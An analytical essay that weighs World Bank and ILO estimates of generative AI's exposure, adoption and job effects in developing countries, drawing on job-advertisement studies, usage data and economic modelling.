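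The better test depends on the job. A teacher can draft a lesson plan on a phone, but an accountant would struggle to do the books on one. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), published in August, is optimistic about phones and promotes "small AI". The term covers models small enough to run offline on a phone or laptop, tools built for one narrow task, and larger models that people reach from a basic phone by voice call or text message. In Ghana, a tutoring service called Rori teaches mathematics by text message. Two half-hour sessions a week for eight months produced nearly a full year of learning, at a cost of about five dollars per student. Nuru, an app that works offline, diagnosed diseased leaves better than agricultural advisers did.

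The case for starting with phones is practical. In the Bank's survey of formal firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, only about three in ten workers used a computer every day, while the great majority of firms used messaging apps.

But these successes don't show that a phone would remove the bottleneck. Rori helps students and Nuru helps farmers, but neither result measures whether a teacher or an adviser gets more done. Nuru's recognition of plant diseases also isn't generative AI, the technology the exposure estimates cover. An AI adviser on WhatsApp in Kenya is a closer test, since it was meant to help small business owners with their own work, but according to the World Bank, only businesses that were already doing well benefited. A phone may be enough to reach people with useful AI, but it is much less clear that it would help most workers in those 66.9 million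 jobs do their work better.

### A hopeful report and a worried background paper

The World Bank's 2026 report estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2 percent in high-income ones. It could make another 16.2 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries more productive. The report's press release, *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), gives the matching figure for high-income countries as 18.7 percent.

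These figures are almost certainly not adjusted for internet access or task content. The report's notes define exposed jobs by the ILO's four gradients and describe no further adjustment. The background paper's estimates that account for internet access cover only 49 countries, while the report's exposure chart covers 137. The paper's task adjustment does not produce shares of jobs. A shop assistant in Guinea-Bissau with no internet access therefore counts towards the 16.2 percent just as one in Warsaw counts towards the 18.7 percent.

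The report's foreword, by the Bank's chief economist Indermit Gill, instead puts the share of jobs that AI could automate at "less than a tenth" in developing economies and "more than a third" in high-income ones. The high-income figure is inconsistent with 14.2 percent. It looks more like the share of all exposed jobs, including those that AI would augment. The lower figures in the main text are the ones to use.

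The case for optimism is that AI could augment 3.6 jobs in developing countries for every one it could automate, compared with 1.3 in high-income countries. The World Bank therefore concludes that AI's greatest promise for developing countries lies in helping workers do more, not in replacing them. *Disruption without Dividend?* starts from the same index and finds a similar balance, so developing countries look relatively well placed when judged by occupation alone. Its warning comes from also examining which of these workers are online and what tasks they do.

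The two readings are compatible if the first describes what could happen eventually and the second describes what is likely to happen sooner. The press release blurs this distinction by saying that 16.2 percent of jobs "could see productivity meaningfully boosted". That figure is based on an exposure score, which measures neither productivity nor the size of any gain. The full report is more careful, saying that the benefits depend on electricity, internet connections and skills, and warning that AI could close off a route into middle-class work. The share of jobs that could gain is nearly the same in developing and advanced economies, but the World Bank expects the productivity benefits to be more than twice as large in advanced economies if current adoption trends continue. About two-thirds of that difference comes from the wider use of AI in advanced economies.

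## Have the predicted effects on jobs appeared?

Some of the predicted effects have appeared. Employers in high-income countries have advertised fewer of the jobs that AI can most easily replace, and hiring has slowed in South Asia's outsourcing industry. Across developing countries as a whole, the effect has been too small to detect. This fits the exposure estimates, which put few jobs there at risk. But few people in those countries were using the technology when researchers collected the data, so a small effect was likely whether or not the estimates were right.

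### Use lags far behind exposure

The World Bank's 2026 report compares exposure with the use of ChatGPT in April 2025. Nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT. The share was 5.8 percent in the upper-middle-income group, 4.7 percent in the lower-middle-income group and only 0.7 percent in the low-income group. Internet users in high-income countries were thus about 36 times as likely to use it as those in low-income countries, although exposure was only about three times as high.

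The percentages cover only people who are online, so a lack of internet access can't explain this gap. The World Bank attributes it to firms and people being less ready to use AI productively. That is plausible, but a comparison of averages can't show which obstacle matters most.

The figure of 36 is also shaky. It comes from website traffic, which is counted by internet address, not by person. Someone with a phone and a laptop may count twice, which probably inflates the figures for rich countries most. The data are also old, ending in May 2025 according to *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* (Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues, 2026). Microsoft's estimates for early 2026, which cover all generative AI tools and compare broader groups of countries, show a much narrower gap. In developed countries, 27.5 percent of people aged 15 to 64 used such a tool, compared with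 15.4 percent in developing ones, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). Even so, that gap had grown by 1.5 percentage points since the second half of 2025.

Firms show a similar pattern. In the World Bank's survey of six developing countries, about 20 percent of formal firms with at least five workers had recently used a chatbot, compared with 34 percent in the United States. The shares were 10 and 24 percent for AI agents and automated workflows, which are more likely to replace work. But the survey misses most of the workforce. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90 percent of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half are self-employed.

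Women also use AI less than men. Himal Press' *AI puts more jobs at risk in rich countries than developing ones* (2026) quotes the World Bank report on a review of 76 studies from more than 100 countries, which found that adoption was about 16 percent higher among men in 2025 (for example, 29 percent of men if 25 percent of women used the tools). In developing countries, women are 13 percent less likely than men to own a smartphone and 12 percent less likely to use mobile internet, which probably explains part of the difference. Women's jobs are more exposed to AI in many countries, so exposure scores alone would suggest that women there use it more than men.

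### Do people use AI for the tasks the scores predict?

Exposure scores do better at predicting which occupations use AI. In the World Bank's *From predictions to practice*, Demombynes, Langbein and Weber compared the scores with a week of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from November 2025. Occupations with high scores generally had high use, and very few had high exposure and low use, or low exposure and high use.

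Managers were the main exception, with high exposure but fairly low use. The three economists suggest that managers may worry about privacy or lack the time to experiment. The index may also overstate managers' exposure, as Gmyrek and colleagues suspected the Felten scores did.

In middle-income countries, information and communications technology work accounted for 48 percent of Claude use and teaching for 24 percent. The comparison left out low-income countries because they had too few conversations. These shares don't necessarily describe the users' jobs, because Anthropic sorts conversations by task and then links the tasks to occupations. A student's request for an explanation of photosynthesis might therefore count as teaching.

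Much of the generative AI use in poorer countries is schoolwork. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) studied 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They sampled up to 250 users from each of 227 countries and territories and kept only people with at least five conversations. An AI model sorted the conversations by purpose and agreed moderately with two human reviewers.

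In two-thirds of the countries, most users used AI mainly for schooling. This use was more common in poorer countries (a rank correlation with national income of −0.64), while leisure use was more common in richer ones (0.69). Paid work also made up a somewhat larger share of use in poorer countries (−0.38). These correlations come from early adopters, who are unlikely to resemble the wider population. Still, they are a reason not to treat a country's overall AI use as a measure of how much its workers use AI on the job.

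Daepp and Slaughter also found that users in Asia and Africa wrote in English far more often than the languages spoken there would suggest, especially where models handled the local languages badly. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Fan and Nguyen (2026) identify not having English as an official language as an obstacle to adoption. Neither the exposure scores nor the data on internet access would show this language barrier. Fan and Nguyen also find that use in developing economies remains largely limited to a small group of professionals.

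### Job advertisements after ChatGPT

Use of generative AI does not show whether anyone has lost work, so the World Bank studied 555 million online job advertisements from 84 countries, dating from the start of 2021 to mid-2025. Lightcast, a labour market data company, collected the advertisements. *Who Takes the Hit?* (2026), a seminar notice from AMRO, a research office for East and Southeast Asian economies, summarises the study.

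The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups change after an event. Suppose advertisements for bookkeepers fall from 1,000 to 850 a month after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while those for electricians fall from 1,000 to 900. The researchers would assume that without ChatGPT, advertisements for bookkeepers would have fallen as much as those for electricians, so they would attribute only the extra fall, about 5 percent, to AI.

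The researchers compared occupations that AI could more easily replace with those it could less easily replace, accounting for overall exposure to generative AI and for sensitivity to interest rates, which were rising at the time. In high-income countries, job advertisements for the more replaceable occupations fell by an average of 5.8 percent relative to the others, and the effect grew over time. In middle- and low-income countries, the effect was much smaller and statistically insignificant.

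Of the report's results, this one is the most likely to show a causal effect. *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, by Liu, Wang and Yu, had already used the same approach for the United States. The approach assumes that the two groups of occupations would have followed similar paths without ChatGPT. Even if that is true, the approach measures job advertisements rather than employment, and a firm can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. It also misses any effect that AI has on all occupations equally, such as faster growth across the economy.

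A statistically insignificant result does not rule out an effect on jobs. Online job advertisements cover only part of the labour market in poorer countries, and an average can hide large effects in particular places. The World Bank cites a study of China that found clear displacement between 2018 and 2024, especially in entry-level and well-paid jobs in larger, richer cities.

Among countries with similar incomes, the effect was larger where people used generative AI more, had more schooling and spoke better English, and where the economy specialised in digital services. This part of the analysis is only correlational, and countries with those features differ in many other ways. Still, it suggests that English-speaking countries with large outsourcing industries should feel the effects early, even if they are poor.

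### Growth in the exposed sectors

The World Bank also reports that employment in developing countries shifted towards the sectors most exposed to AI. It sorted sectors into four groups by exposure and tracked each group's share of employment over the most recent ten-year period with data between 2012 and 2023. The least exposed group's share fell by about 4 percentage points, while the most exposed group's rose by at least 1.

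The figures mainly reflect people leaving farming and other manual work for services, as they usually do when countries grow richer. These figures are not evidence that AI creates jobs, because nearly all of that decade came before ChatGPT.

The employment data are more useful for showing what is at stake. Offices, banks and software companies employ few people in developing countries, but they have been growing. In Kenya, ICT, finance and professional services provided only 2 percent of jobs but accounted for 19 percent of growth between 2006 and 2019. Gmyrek and colleagues worry that future office jobs in these sectors may never appear, but employment data ending in 2023 are too early to test this.

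### South Asia's outsourcing industry

South Asia offers the best regional test so far. The World Bank's *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2025) estimates that about 22 percent of jobs there are exposed to AI: 15 percent are likely to benefit, and 7 percent are at greater risk of replacement. It combines the Felten scores with an index of how essential people are likely to remain, for instance because a job involves face-to-face contact or responsibility for decisions. The at-risk share averages 15 percent in other developing countries. South Asia's is lower mainly because so many people there do farm work or other manual jobs.

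To see what had happened since ChatGPT's release, the World Bank analysed 28 million advertisements from 2020 to 2025:

| Comparison | Difference in advertisements after ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Most exposed, most replaceable jobs and less exposed jobs | About 20% lower |
| Call centre agents and machine operators | 24% lower |
| Business services and other jobs | 35% slower growth |
| More and less exposed jobs requiring only secondary school | 24% lower |
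| Entry-level jobs as exposed as a software developer's and those as exposed as an electrician's | 21% slower growth |
| More and less exposed jobs requiring a degree | No change |

Advertisements for lawyers, teachers and architects, who are highly exposed to AI but harder to replace, also kept pace with those for less exposed jobs. This would be expected if AI augments these jobs rather than automating them.

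"Lower" means lower than the comparison group. Advertisements for the most exposed and replaceable jobs still grew by an average of 41 percent, compared with 96 percent for the least exposed. The data overrepresent white-collar jobs in Indian cities, so they provide little evidence about Nepal or the countryside.

A more serious problem is that AI may not have caused the whole gap. The gap opened immediately after ChatGPT's release, which seems very fast for firms that would have had to test the software and reorganise work around it. A slump in the global technology industry could produce much the same pattern, since it would hit programmers and call centres harder than teachers and lawyers. The World Bank's method accounts for each occupation's usual level of hiring and for monthly changes that affect all occupations, but neither adjustment would remove the effect of a slump confined to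 technology. AI probably explains part of the gap, but the 20 percent figure may overstate its effect.

Slower hiring by firms that sell abroad can be hard to interpret. By March 2025, 12 percent of job advertisements in South Asian business services listed AI skills, compared with 4 percent elsewhere. Wages in business services fell by 8 percent relative to other jobs, yet India's technology exports continued to grow rapidly. Exports would probably suffer if foreign clients were using AI to bring the work back to their own countries. Their growth is more consistent with Indian firms using AI to produce more with fewer new recruits, although it could also reflect rising demand for services that have little to do with AI.

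The 2026 report gives a much smaller estimate for South Asia. Using data on 196,202 firms, the World Bank found that job advertisements fell by 1.6 percent at more exposed firms, relative to less exposed ones, after ChatGPT's release. The effect was smaller among local firms than among those with global connections, particularly affiliates of multinationals, which can move automated work across borders. Both estimates can be right, because the 20 percent refers to the occupations most at risk, while the 1.6 percent covers hiring by firms of all kinds and is therefore a better guide to the labour market as a whole.

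A World Bank summary (2026) describes the outsourcing results as "job losses" among younger workers with upper-middle skills. The job advertisements support a weaker claim, that employers are hiring fewer of these workers than they otherwise would, though this may still hurt graduates looking for a first job.

### Can the scores be trusted?

In the World Bank's comparison, the correlations between five measures of exposure to language models or generative AI ranged from 0.72 to 0.91. This agreement gives the measures some support, but researchers built them in much the same way, from standard lists of tasks or abilities and someone's judgement of what AI can do. If the task lists are out of date or the judges share a mistaken view of AI, all the measures will be wrong.

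The match between exposure scores and Claude conversations is stronger evidence than agreement between indices because it is based on what people actually do, although the comparison still relies on the American list of tasks that several indices use. The match supports using exposure scores to identify the occupations where people will use AI, but not to predict whether those people will earn more or lose their jobs.

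Using AI doesn't guarantee a benefit either. In the Kenyan trial of an AI business adviser, struggling businesses did worse with it. Their owners were more likely to follow generic advice that didn't suit them, while owners of stronger businesses asked for tailored advice and put it into practice more successfully. The scores measure only potential, so the trial doesn't refute them, but it is evidence against treating augmentation potential as a forecast of higher productivity.

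The exposure scores also become outdated quickly. The ILO built its indices in 2023 and 2025, before the AI agents of late 2026, which can do long office tasks on their own. The World Bank acknowledged in 2025 that existing indices probably understate exposure. The evidence on hiring also stops in mid-2025, so the small effects found in developing countries come from a period when most people used AI as a chatbot.

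The 2026 report addresses this with scenarios. In the moderate scenario, 2.5 percent of the occupations not yet exposed become exposed each year, and about 25 percent of employment in developing countries is exposed by 2035. In the advanced scenario, the rate is 10 percent a year, AI spreads to routine manual work, and the exposed share of employment passes 50 percent. The report assumes these rates rather than forecasting them from what new models can do.

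The World Bank argues that adoption will matter more than technical progress, because rapid adoption could multiply use in developing countries by nearly 20, while rapid progress would multiply exposure by only four. This argument is weak because current use is so low that even a modest rise would be a large multiple. Better AI could also speed up adoption, for instance by working well in more languages, so the two are hard to separate.

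### Adding new jobs to the estimate

Exposure scores cover existing jobs, so they leave out new work that AI creates. Some of this work has already appeared. According to the World Bank, the share of job advertisements in South Asia asking for AI skills rose from 2.9 percent in January 2023 to 6.5 percent in March 2025, and such jobs paid about 28 percent more than similar ones. But these jobs go mostly to people with advanced technical skills. In the first half of 2025, the share of jobs requiring AI skills was more than five times as high in high-income countries as in middle-income ones.

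Cheaper production could create many more ordinary jobs. If AI lets an accounting firm cut its prices, more small businesses may hire it, and the firm may need more staff even though each account takes less work. To estimate such effects, the World Bank built MANAGE-AI, a computable general equilibrium model, which represents the whole economy as linked markets and calculates the prices and wages at which supply matches demand in all of them. MANAGE-AI repeats the calculation for each year, so investment in one year affects production in the next.

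The model divides what firms use into "hardware", meaning physical labour and machines, and "software", meaning mental work and AI. AI can replace people within the software part but also makes the hardware part more productive. A bank that automates loan applications needs fewer clerks, but if it then opens more branches, it needs builders. In a post for eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, Gmyrek explains that the model takes its estimates of which occupations AI could affect from the ILO's exposure index.

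The Bank applied it first to Poland. The World Bank's *AI could boost Poland's economy by up to 12% by 2035* (2026) estimates that AI could raise GDP by 1.3 to 12.1 percent, depending on how quickly firms invest and workers adapt. TVP World's *AI could lift Poland's GDP 12% by 2035* reports a projected shortfall of 3,000 jobs by 2035 if workers can change sectors easily, but 341,000 if they can't. Even if they can, employment in finance and insurance would be 24.8 percent lower than expected without AI adoption, while construction would gain jobs.

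This only partly answers the objection about new jobs. The model can show how losses in banking might lead to gains in construction, but any errors in the exposure scores carry over into its results, which also depend on assumptions about how easily workers move. Poland is also a high-income country where most work is formal. A version for Kenya or Bangladesh would need to account for workers who lose an office job but still count as employed because they sell goods on the street.
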